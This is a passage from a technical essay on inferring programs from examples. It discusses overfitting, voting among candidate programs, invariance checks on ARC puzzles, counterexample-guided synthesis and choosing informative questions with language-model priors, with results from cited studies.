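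The figure of 100 independent rules exaggerates the risk for language models, because many of the programs they write do the same thing. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports that 32 programs written separately for the same task behaved in only 4.3 different ways on average for string tasks and 3.3 for Python problems. Programs that behave identically pass or fail together, so duplicates don't increase the risk. A wrong rule is also much less likely to produce a whole coloured grid correctly by luck than to give a correct yes-or-no answer.

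These two facts may explain why heavy selection can work on ARC. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system that writes up to 500 programs per puzzle. It ranks them first by how many example grids they reproduce completely, then by how many individual cells they get right, and builds new programs from the best ones. The two highest-ranked programs produce the answers, with no held-out check. In a trial on 60 puzzles with 200 model calls each, the system solved 45 puzzles with four rounds of this process and 42 with a single round. Repeated selection on the same examples did no visible harm, although the difference could be due to chance.

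More candidates can still make it harder to pick the right one. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, trained a small language model to write output grids for ARC puzzles directly. A wider search raised the average number of candidate grids per puzzle from 9.3 to 84.7, and the share of puzzles with the right grid among the candidates from 76.0% to 83.5%. But the share for which the system chose the right grid, with two guesses allowed, rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%.

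### Leaving out each case in turn

A learner with few examples can use a *leave-one-out* check. The learner sets aside one example, forms a rule from the rest, and tests the rule on the example set aside, then repeats this for each of the other examples.

Suppose the cases are 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and the method is to find the lowest-degree polynomial that fits them. The method finds x² from all three cases, but a straight line from any two.

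| Held-out case | Rule from the other two | Output for the held-out input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 5x − 6 | −1 |
| 2 → 4 | 4x − 3 | 5 |
| 3 → 9 | 3x − 2 | 7 |

The method fails every round. If the target is x², this is a false alarm, because the rule from all three cases is right. The check tests how well the method works with one case fewer, not whether that rule is right, and two points are too few to determine a quadratic. If the learner also had 4 → 16, any three of the four cases would give x², and the method would pass every round.

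Checking a rule against held-out examples can also let a wrong rule pass. Suppose a learner sees [3, 8, 5] → 5, [7, 1, 4] → 4 and [2, 9, 6] → 6, and each example is held out in turn. A method that proposes "take the third element" passes every round, and so does one that proposes "take the last element". The held-out examples can't distinguish the two rules because every list has three elements. The rules differ on a longer list such as [4, 7, 1, 8], where the first gives 1 and the second gives 8.

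Preferring the simpler rule doesn't help here, since both are short. In *Parsimony and Overfitting*, McIntyre (2026) makes the related point that simplicity in philosophical arguments protects against fitting random noise, but not against systematically biased data. Lists that all have the same length are biased in this sense, even though every output is correct.

### Agreement among separate rules

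The remaining checks don't use up any examples. One is to form several rules separately and compare their outputs on inputs whose correct outputs nobody knows. *UCoder* (2025) states the underlying assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". If that is true, correct programs will produce the same outputs, while the outputs of wrong ones will differ from those and from one another.

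*Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a simple system that runs each program on a set of inputs and records the outputs, including any errors. It groups programs with identical records and returns the shortest program from the largest group, preferring groups in which every run succeeded.

Requiring identical records can split the vote. If six of ten programs are right on normal lists but handle an empty list in three different ways, they may split into three groups of two and lose to three wrong programs that agree. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead chooses the program that disagrees least with the others. This consistently did better than strict matching, which was only marginally better than not voting.

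*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* measured the effect of voting on three kinds of task, including a simplified version of ARC with a single row of cells.

| Task | Without voting | With a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One-row ARC puzzles | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| String transformations | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Python problems | 56.9% | 55.7% |

The gains were small, and on Python problems accuracy fell slightly. A vote favors the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If each of nine rules independently has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, and all the rules that are wrong give the same answer, the vote is right 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only 27% of the time.

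Something similar probably happens with full ARC puzzles. A vote would solve only about half of the puzzles for which Li and colleagues found overfitted programs, and would often return a wrong grid for the rest.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes a system that takes a weighted vote among 6,000 programs per puzzle. Each program votes for the test grid it produces, weighted by the share of examples it fits. This lets the system answer when no program fits every example, but it also lets partly wrong programs outvote ones that do. For example, three programs that fit all the examples have a total weight of 3, while ten that each fit half of them have a total weight of 5. The system solved 52% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles after training on its own attempts, so the score doesn't show how much the vote contributed.

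Agreement between proposed rules is weak evidence when the rules share a source of error. Programs from one language model share its training, and LeGris and colleagues conclude that people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles are not merely idiosyncratic either. If "last element" and "third element" both fit the examples, and most learners think of "last element" first, a vote will choose it for longer lists even when the target is "third element".

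The majority is sometimes wrong even on programming problems with a written description, which leaves less room for interpretation. *X-Coder* (2026) took majority votes among eight solutions written by a version of DeepSeek-R1, compared the winning outputs with verified answers, and found a false-positive rate of 5.27%. Increasing the number of solutions from four to sixteen made the winning outputs more accurate.

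Checking a rule can also miss errors because of which inputs are chosen. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) examined methods that eliminate programs until all those left agree on a fixed set of inputs, then return one at random. These methods failed to find the intended program in roughly 25% of tasks in one group of domains and 15% in another. In those tasks, the returned program matched the intended one on every input the methods had examined but differed on others.

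### Changes that should not matter

Rotating every grid in an ARC puzzle by 90 degrees should rotate the solution too. Swapping colours consistently throughout the puzzle or reordering the examples shouldn't change the underlying rule. A solver can therefore solve several altered versions of a puzzle, undo the changes in each answer, and compare the results.

To find an odd patch, o3 looked for the largest colour number. Recolouring could expose rules like this. After swapping the numbers of the patch and its surroundings throughout one demonstration, o3's rule no longer fits, but "the patch that differs from its surroundings" still does.

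The solver should form a new rule for each altered puzzle, since running the old program could make a correct rule look wrong. Suppose the rule is that objects fall to the bottom of the grid. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn makes the objects move sideways in every example, so the original program fails.

Franzen and colleagues use this idea to generate answers and to choose between them. They make 16 versions of each puzzle by rotating or reflecting it, changing its colours and reordering its examples. The model proposes grids for each version. It then calculates the probability of every proposed grid under another 16 versions, and the system multiplies these probabilities.

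Multiplying the probabilities across versions penalises an answer that is improbable in even one of them. With four versions, a grid with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 has a higher average than a grid with 0.3 in all four, but a lower product (about 0.0007 compared with 0.0081).

The table shows how accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles rose as the researchers added each part of the method. The system had two guesses per puzzle.

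| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Also train on the puzzle's own examples | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Also generate answers from 16 versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Also multiply probabilities across 16 versions | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Also search systematically for likely answers | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Generating answers from altered versions added 12 points for the smaller model and 18 for the larger one, though some of this gain may come from having 16 candidates instead of two. The next step measures the effect of the consistency check better because it changes only how the system chooses among the candidates. It added 6.6 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger one. In the final version of the larger system, multiplying the probabilities gave 71.6%, while averaging them gave 66.6%.

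Franzen and colleagues also prove that the combined probabilities are at least as accurate as those from the separate versions are on average. They measure accuracy by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the true probabilities. The divergence of the combination equals the average divergence of the separate versions plus log Z, which is never positive because Z is never greater than 1. If the model gives identical predictions for every version, Z is 1 and there is no gain. The check therefore can't correct a mistake that the model makes however the puzzle is turned or recoloured.

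This check also requires knowing which changes to an example shouldn't matter. Some are obvious for ARC puzzles, but it is hard to think of any for the number pairs 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. For the three-element lists, a learner could test whether adding a fourth element changes the answer, but only someone who knows the target rule can say whether it should.

### Removing or corrupting a case

A rule that depends heavily on one example may be unreliable, particularly if that example could be wrong. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single error changes what language models infer. They showed each model ten examples and asked for a Python function. In the noisy version, one example had a wrong output, and the prompt warned that some examples might contain errors. They counted a task as solved only if the function was right on all ten test cases.

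One group of tasks used the Atbash cipher, which replaces A with Z, B with Y, and so on. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 tasks with clean examples and 65 with noisy ones, but the two sets of solved tasks were different.

| DeepSeek-R1's results | Atbash (100 tasks) | List functions (250 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both times | 50 | 165 |
| Solved neither time | 20 | 54 |
| Solved only with clean examples | 15 | 25 |
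| Solved only with one wrong example | 15 | 6 |

The result stayed the same for only 70% of the Atbash tasks, even though overall accuracy didn't change. The model often mistook the cipher for one that shifts every letter by the same distance. The result stayed the same for 87.6% of the list function tasks, and most of the changes were for the worse.

Some of these changes might well have occurred even if the model had seen the clean examples both times, since its answers vary from run to run. If each run had an independent 65% chance of success, the two results would agree about 55% of the time. The observed agreement of 70% is higher, but it suggests that one successful run is weak evidence that the model can reliably find a rule.

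When one example in ten was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.3% on ciphers that shift every letter equally, but fell from 48.0% to 34.7% on Atbash. A change in the average score is therefore a poor measure of stability, and comparing results task by task is better.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a method close to a held-out check. A model proposes some rules from random subsets of the examples and one from the full set. The system then runs every rule on all the examples and keeps the one that gets the most right. Each rule from a subset is therefore tested on some examples the model did not see when proposing it. The researchers compared this method with a majority vote over several sampled chains of reasoning when one example in ten was wrong.

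| Task and model | Majority vote | Best rule from subsets and full set |
|---|---|---|
| Atbash, GPT-4o | 29.0% | 51.0% |
| Atbash, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| List functions, GPT-4o | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| List functions, DeepSeek-V3 | 56.0% | 62.8% |

The researchers attribute the advantage to different subsets producing more varied rules. Running the rules on the examples may be just as important, because a majority vote can choose a rule that fails on several of them. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects or show how much the unseen cases contributed.

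*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) combines stability with voting. The method divides the examples into groups, forms a program from each group, and runs the programs on a common set of inputs. The most common pattern of outputs wins. If it has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the winner stays the same even if someone changes the votes of up to

(v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2

groups, rounded down. With six votes against two, this is 1. One corrupted group could reduce the lead to five against three, but two could produce a tie.

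The guarantee covers only the outcome of the vote, not whether the winning program is right. Programs that agree on the common inputs can still differ on other inputs. Each group must also contain enough examples to identify the rule. With only three examples, each group would contain one, and a single pair such as 2 → 4 suggests doubling at least as strongly as squaring.

### Constants copied from the examples

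A person can also read the rule and look for values copied from the examples. The patch that displays {"foo": "bar"} for every value is an obvious case. "Delete the first 0 if there is one, otherwise the first 2" is less obvious, but the 0 is suspicious because it only explains one list. It helps to ask whether the rule would still make sense if that list had contained a 7 instead.

*Semantic Voting* partly automates this inspection by choosing the shortest program from a group, since each exception makes a program longer. But this choice is only among programs that already agree on every input in the vote. If all the programs in the winning group contain the same exception, the shortest one will too.

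Some constants copied from the examples belong in the rule. One of the harder list-function tasks always puts the number 4 in the fourth position of the output, so a correct program has to contain a 4. Checking for copied values also misses some wrong rules. For example, it would not catch "take the last element" when the target is "take the third element", because the wrong rule contains no copied values.

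## Choosing new cases that separate rival rules

"Take the last element" and "take the third element" give the same output on any list of three. A list of four can separate them, as long as someone knows the right output. An input is a *distinguishing input* if two rules that fit the examples give different outputs on it. A learner who can ask an oracle for the right output can look for such inputs and ask about them first.

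### What a question is worth

Suppose someone has seen 2, 4, 6 in Wason's number task and thinks four rules are equally likely. The table shows what each rule predicts for four possible tests.

| Rule | 8, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 9 | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | yes | no | no | no |
| Any numbers rising by two | yes | no | yes | no |
| Any increasing numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
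| Any three even numbers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Expected information | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

*Entropy* measures the learner's uncertainty about the rule. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the rules, where p is the probability of each rule. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information from a test is how much its answer reduces this entropy on average.

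For 1, 2, 9, the chance of a "yes" is 1/4. A "yes" would leave one rule, a gain of 2 bits. A "no" would leave three rules, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the gain would be only 0.42 bits. The average gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

A quicker way to get the same number is to calculate the entropy of the predicted answers. Each rule gives a definite answer, so all the uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about the rule, and hearing the answer removes exactly that much. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, prove that the expected information equals this entropy whenever the rules are deterministic. For 1, 2, 9, the answers have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the oracle sometimes made mistakes, the expected information would be less than the entropy.

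Testing both 3, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 10 shows which of the four rules is correct, because each rule predicts a different pair of answers.

A question with many possible outputs can provide more than one bit of information. GPT-4's rules "third element", "middle element" and "third from the end" give three different outputs on a list of seven different numbers, so asking for the correct output on that list identifies the right rule and provides 1.58 bits.

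How much information a question provides also depends on the prior. If the learner gives "even numbers rising by two" a probability of 70% and the other three rules 10% each, asking about 3, 5, 7 provides only 0.72 bits on average, because the learner already expects a "no".

Always asking the most informative next question is a *greedy* strategy, and planning several questions ahead can require fewer. Chan and Cotterell cite a 2004 result by Sanjoy Dasgupta that the greedy strategy needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely rule. This limit is loose, since the factor is about 28 for a thousand equally likely rules.

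### The counterexample loop

An older method doesn't calculate the value of questions at all. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* in 2006. It has four steps:

1. Find a program that fits the examples collected so far. (There may be none at first.)
2. Give the program to a checker, which looks for an input on which it fails.
3. If the checker finds one, add that counterexample to the examples and return to step 1.
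4. If the checker finds none, return the program.

*Formal Inductive Synthesis* (Seshia, 2016) gives a small example in which a program must return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The checker has a full description of this task: the result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

| Examples so far (x, y) | Proposed program | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return x | (0, 1) |
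| (0, 1) | Return y | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Return 1 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | Return y if x ≤ y, otherwise x | None |

"Return 1" is an overfitted rule, and the loop corrected it with one more example. Each overfitted candidate adds a round, so *Overfitting in Synthesis* could use the number of rounds as a sign of overfitting.

If the rule space is finite and contains a correct program, the loop must end, because every counterexample eliminates at least one program. With infinitely many programs it may never end. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) proves that using a checker that always returns the smallest counterexample does not change which classes of programs a learner can eventually learn, although it might affect the speed.

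A counterexample always eliminates the current candidate, but it can leave many other wrong rules. Suppose the target is "increasing numbers" and the candidate is "even numbers rising by two". Both 3, 5, 7 and 1, 2, 9 are counterexamples. The first leaves two of the four rules, while the second leaves only the target, despite having had the lower expected value. A checker with access to the target can choose the case that eliminates the most rules, but a learner has to choose before seeing the answer.

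In *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*, Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2018) select a subset of examples for problems that have more known examples than a synthesiser could easily handle. They prove that if all programs are equally likely, the example with the least likely output, given the examples already chosen, eliminates the most remaining programs. Their system trains a neural network to predict each output from the examples already chosen, then adds the example to whose true output the network assigned the lowest probability.

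One problem is to recover a drawing program from a 32-by-32-pixel picture, where each pixel counts as an example. The system picked about 15% of the 1,024 pixels. The counterexample loop used far fewer but took longer, because it had to search for a new program after each counterexample.

### Asking where two programs disagree

The counterexample loop needs a checker that can examine a whole program, but many users can only give the right output for one input at a time. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, developed a method for this situation. *Sciduction* (2012) describes the steps:

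1. Choose one or more inputs at random and ask the oracle for their outputs.
2. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
3. Search for a second program that also fits but behaves differently, along with an input on which the two disagree.
4. If there is one, ask the oracle about that input, add the answer to the examples, and return to step 2.
5. If there isn't, return the first program, since every program that still fits behaves in the same way.

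Both searches use a constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver can search without listing every program because the programs are loop-free combinations of parts from a fixed library.

The method was originally meant to help people understand malicious software whose code had been deliberately made hard to read. Such a program can serve as the oracle, because anyone can run it on a chosen input and record the output. One example contained a loop with several switches that changed on each pass. In less than half a second, the method replaced it with four short steps that together multiply the input by 45: multiply the input by 4, add the input, multiply that sum by 8, and add the sum again.

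Each question eliminates at least one of the two programs, but it may eliminate very few of the other programs that fit the examples, because the solver doesn't check what they would output. *Sciduction* reports that the method needed few rounds in practice.

*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) gives a framework for combining both kinds of question in one system. Jha and Seshia point out that when checking a whole program takes a lot of work, a system can query distinguishing inputs until only one program fits, then check only that one.

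### Language models choosing their own questions

A language model can also choose which new cases to ask about. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,114 hidden Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, taken from three collections of programming problems. In the main test, a model starts with ten input-output examples. It can request the outputs for further inputs of its choice, up to a total of 30 examples, and can submit a program for checking twice.

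The check uses *differential testing*. Two software tools search for inputs that make the submitted program and the hidden function behave differently, and the model receives any counterexample they find. No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way, so a wrong program can still pass.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, solving 52.7% of the problems, or 59.5% when it could see the function's name. The weakest of the 18 models, Llama 3.2 3B, solved 4.8% without the names. As of March 2026, the *CodeARC* leaderboard listed only these 18 models, all released by early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

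Across the versions with and without function names, 1,506 of the 2,228 first programs that o3-mini wrote fitted all ten opening examples. Of those, 640 (42%) failed the differential test, so further questions were necessary. This failure rate is higher than most of the rates for other tasks. One likely reason is that the tools search for inputs that expose an error, whereas most of the other studies used ordinary test cases.

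Some differences that new cases reveal may not matter to a user. In one example, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different by putting them into a set. Python raises an error if any of the items is itself a list. The model's program compared the items in pairs and handled such lists without an error, so it failed the test. After seeing the counterexample, the model switched to a set and passed.

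More examples helped only moderately. The table combines both versions of the problems. With a limit of ten, the opening examples left no room for the model's own questions.

| Limit on examples | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| 30 | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Asking more questions did not indicate success. Without function names, o3-mini used an average of 16 examples, while Llama 3.2 3B used more than 29. Weaker models probably kept asking because they hadn't found a program that fitted.

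Wei and colleagues also tried to train a model to choose more informative inputs. They gave GPT-4o the hidden functions and had it choose such inputs and explain each choice. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these records. Llama's score rose from 19.3% to 25.3% with function names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% without them.

### A language model as the prior

Chan and Cotterell take the choice of questions away from the language model. They use the model to propose programs and to estimate how plausible each one is, and they calculate the value of each question from those programs. The method works as follows:

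1. Show the language model the opening examples and sample 64 programs. The probability that the model gives a program's text serves as its prior.
2. Run the programs on 64 test inputs, which another language model generated to resemble the problem's examples. Discard programs that don't fit the examples, and group the rest by their outputs, so that two programs belong together only if they agree on all 64 inputs.
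3. If one group has more than half of the total weight, stop and return a program from it.
4. Otherwise, calculate the entropy of the predicted answers for each test input, and ask the oracle about the input with the highest entropy.
5. Remove the programs that predicted the wrong answer, and return to step 3.

If too few programs survive, the method samples 64 more with the new examples in the prompt. These examples make the language model more likely to propose programs that fit the answers, so the method would count the same evidence twice. It corrects for this by weighting each program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one.

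The examples [3, 8, 5] → 5, [7, 1, 4] → 4 and [2, 9, 6] → 6 all fit three rules: return the last element, the third element or the median. Suppose that 28 of the 64 programs return the last element, 20 return the third and 16 return the median, all with equal weight. For [1, 2, 6, 9, 8], the third element and the median are both 6, so the answer would provide 0.99 bits of information on average. For [9, 2, 7, 4, 1], the three rules give 1, 7 and 4, so the answer would provide 1.55 bits on average. The method would therefore choose the second list, where any of the three answers would rule out the other two rules.

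Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. The limit depends on the least information an answer can give, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely answer. In the number task, testing 3, 5, 7 gives at least 1 bit, while testing 1, 2, 9 could give only 0.42 bits, if the answer is "no".

Let p be the initial weight of the target's group, and suppose every answer guarantees at least γ bits. The right answer then had a probability of at most 2^(−γ), so removing the programs that disagree with it multiplies the target group's share by at least 2^γ. After t questions, the share is at least p × 2^(γt). The method stops once any group passes one half, so if p is no more than one half, the number of questions is at most

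⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the target's group starts with 1% of the weight and every answer guarantees 1 bit, the limit is six questions. At 0.7 bits it is nine.

Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more test inputs. The method runs every program on all of them but asks the oracle about only a few. More test inputs also split the programs into smaller groups, so p falls and the limit on questions rises. But p can't fall below the prior probability of the target program, so as long as every answer provides at least γ bits, the limit has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the error rate, unlike the sample-size bound. With 64 inputs, the guarantee about the error rate is weak. If the language model gave the returned program a prior probability of one in a million, and the user accepts a 2% chance of a misleading result, the upper bound on the program's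 error rate is about 28%. This bound applies only if the program belongs to the target's group.

### Results on *CodeARC*

Chan and Cotterell compared their method with the original *CodeARC* procedure, in which the language model chooses its own questions. They used the version without function names, started with one or ten examples, and allowed at most 30 in total. The original procedure could also submit programs for checking twice, while the new method submitted only its final answer.

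| Model | Own questions, 1 example | New method, 1 example | Own questions, 10 examples | New method, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

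The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo with ten opening examples. Ministral did worse with the new method in both settings. It had been unusually good at choosing its own questions, nearly matching a Qwen model four times its size.

The new method also used fewer examples in most settings, by up to 10.5 on average. Most of that difference comes from runs that never found a fitting program, which seem to have used the whole budget of examples. Runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples, including the first one.

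The test inputs came from all ten of the problem's examples, even when the method saw only one, which is a possible objection. When the researchers generated the inputs from the single visible example instead, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points for five of the models. For Qwen2.5 32B it fell from 34.2% to 28.0%, still above the score for the model's own questions.

Choosing questions greedily mainly saved effort, with about one question per run for most models, and was not the main source of the gains. With one opening example, returning a program from the largest group without asking anything scored between 13.6% and 21.7%. Greedy questions added between 2 and 12 points, and questions chosen at random from the test inputs did almost as well. For Qwen2.5 32B, random questions scored 35.3% and greedy ones 33.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

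These models are small by current standards. A stronger one would probably propose the right program more often, which would raise accuracy no matter how the method chose its questions. Accuracy also rose as the method sampled more programs, and was still rising at 256, the largest number the researchers tried.

### A prior that is confident too early

Many of the failures came from stopping on a wrong program. The table shows how the runs with one opening example ended.

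| Model | No proposed program fitted | Stopped on a wrong program | Stopped on a right program | Wrong among those that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 40% | 21% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 52% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 36% | 33% | 52% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13% | 63% | 24% | 72% |
| Ministral 8B | 40% | 42% | 17% | 71% |

If the prior matched how often each kind of program is the target, a group with more than half the weight would be right more than half the time. The last column shows that such a group was usually wrong. Chan and Cotterell found the same problem before any questions were asked. For every model, the largest group was the target's group far less often than its weight implied.

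In the list example, suppose 40 of the 64 programs had returned the last element. That group would have 62.5% of the weight, so the method would return "last element" without asking any questions, even if the target was "third element". The theorem limits how many questions the method asks, but doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. A second part of the theorem shows that the method returns the wrong group exactly when some group with a higher prior weight than the target's also fits every answer.

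Waiting until a group has 90% of the weight would prevent the mistake in this example but require more questions. It wouldn't help if all 64 programs returned the last element, because no question could then separate them. Other failures may occur because a program matches the target on all 64 test inputs but fails on an unusual input that the differential tester finds.

### Who answers, and what it costs

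An existing program used as the oracle can answer with almost no time or effort, so a few wasted questions hardly matter. A person needs more of both. Someone solving a coloured-grid puzzle by hand might have to fill in a hundred cells to answer one question, and a spreadsheet user might not have decided what should happen to an entry with no surname. The most informative question can also be the hardest to answer. If 3, 5, 7 took twice as long to answer as 1, 2, 9, it would give less information per minute.

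Chan and Cotterell report that the method made 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 5 to 10 when the model chose its own questions. The method still finished sooner because its calls were shorter.

All these methods discard any rule that disagrees with the oracle, so a user who mistakenly says that 3, 5, 7 doesn't fit permanently eliminates "increasing numbers." Chan and Cotterell leave handling user mistakes to future work. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* uses a language model to predict the answers instead of asking a person. This saves the user's time, but the model may make the same mistake as the rules it is supposed to separate.

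Sometimes nobody is available to give the right answer for a new case. A person solving an ARC puzzle, for example, may think of a grid for which two rules give different outputs, but can't ask the puzzle's author which output is right. This difference matters only if the two rules also give different outputs for the test grid.

The correct rule may also be missing from the rules under consideration. The method in *Sciduction* is guaranteed to produce a correct program only if its library of parts can express one. Otherwise, it may report that no program fits, or return a wrong program that fits every answer it received.

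The four number rules show how easily the second outcome can occur. Suppose the target is "the last number is larger than the first". The oracle says "yes" to both 3, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 10, and the learner concludes that the rule is "increasing numbers". Every possible pair of answers to these two questions fits exactly one of the four rules, so the answers could never reveal that the target was not among them. Asking about 1, 9, 5 would reveal this, because the oracle says "yes" but none of the four rules accepts that triple.

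That question has no value by the entropy calculation, because all four rules predict the same answer. To find out whether all four are wrong, a learner therefore has to ask about some cases where they agree. Random cases can do this. Like held-out cases, they test the surviving rule regardless of which rivals the learner thought of.
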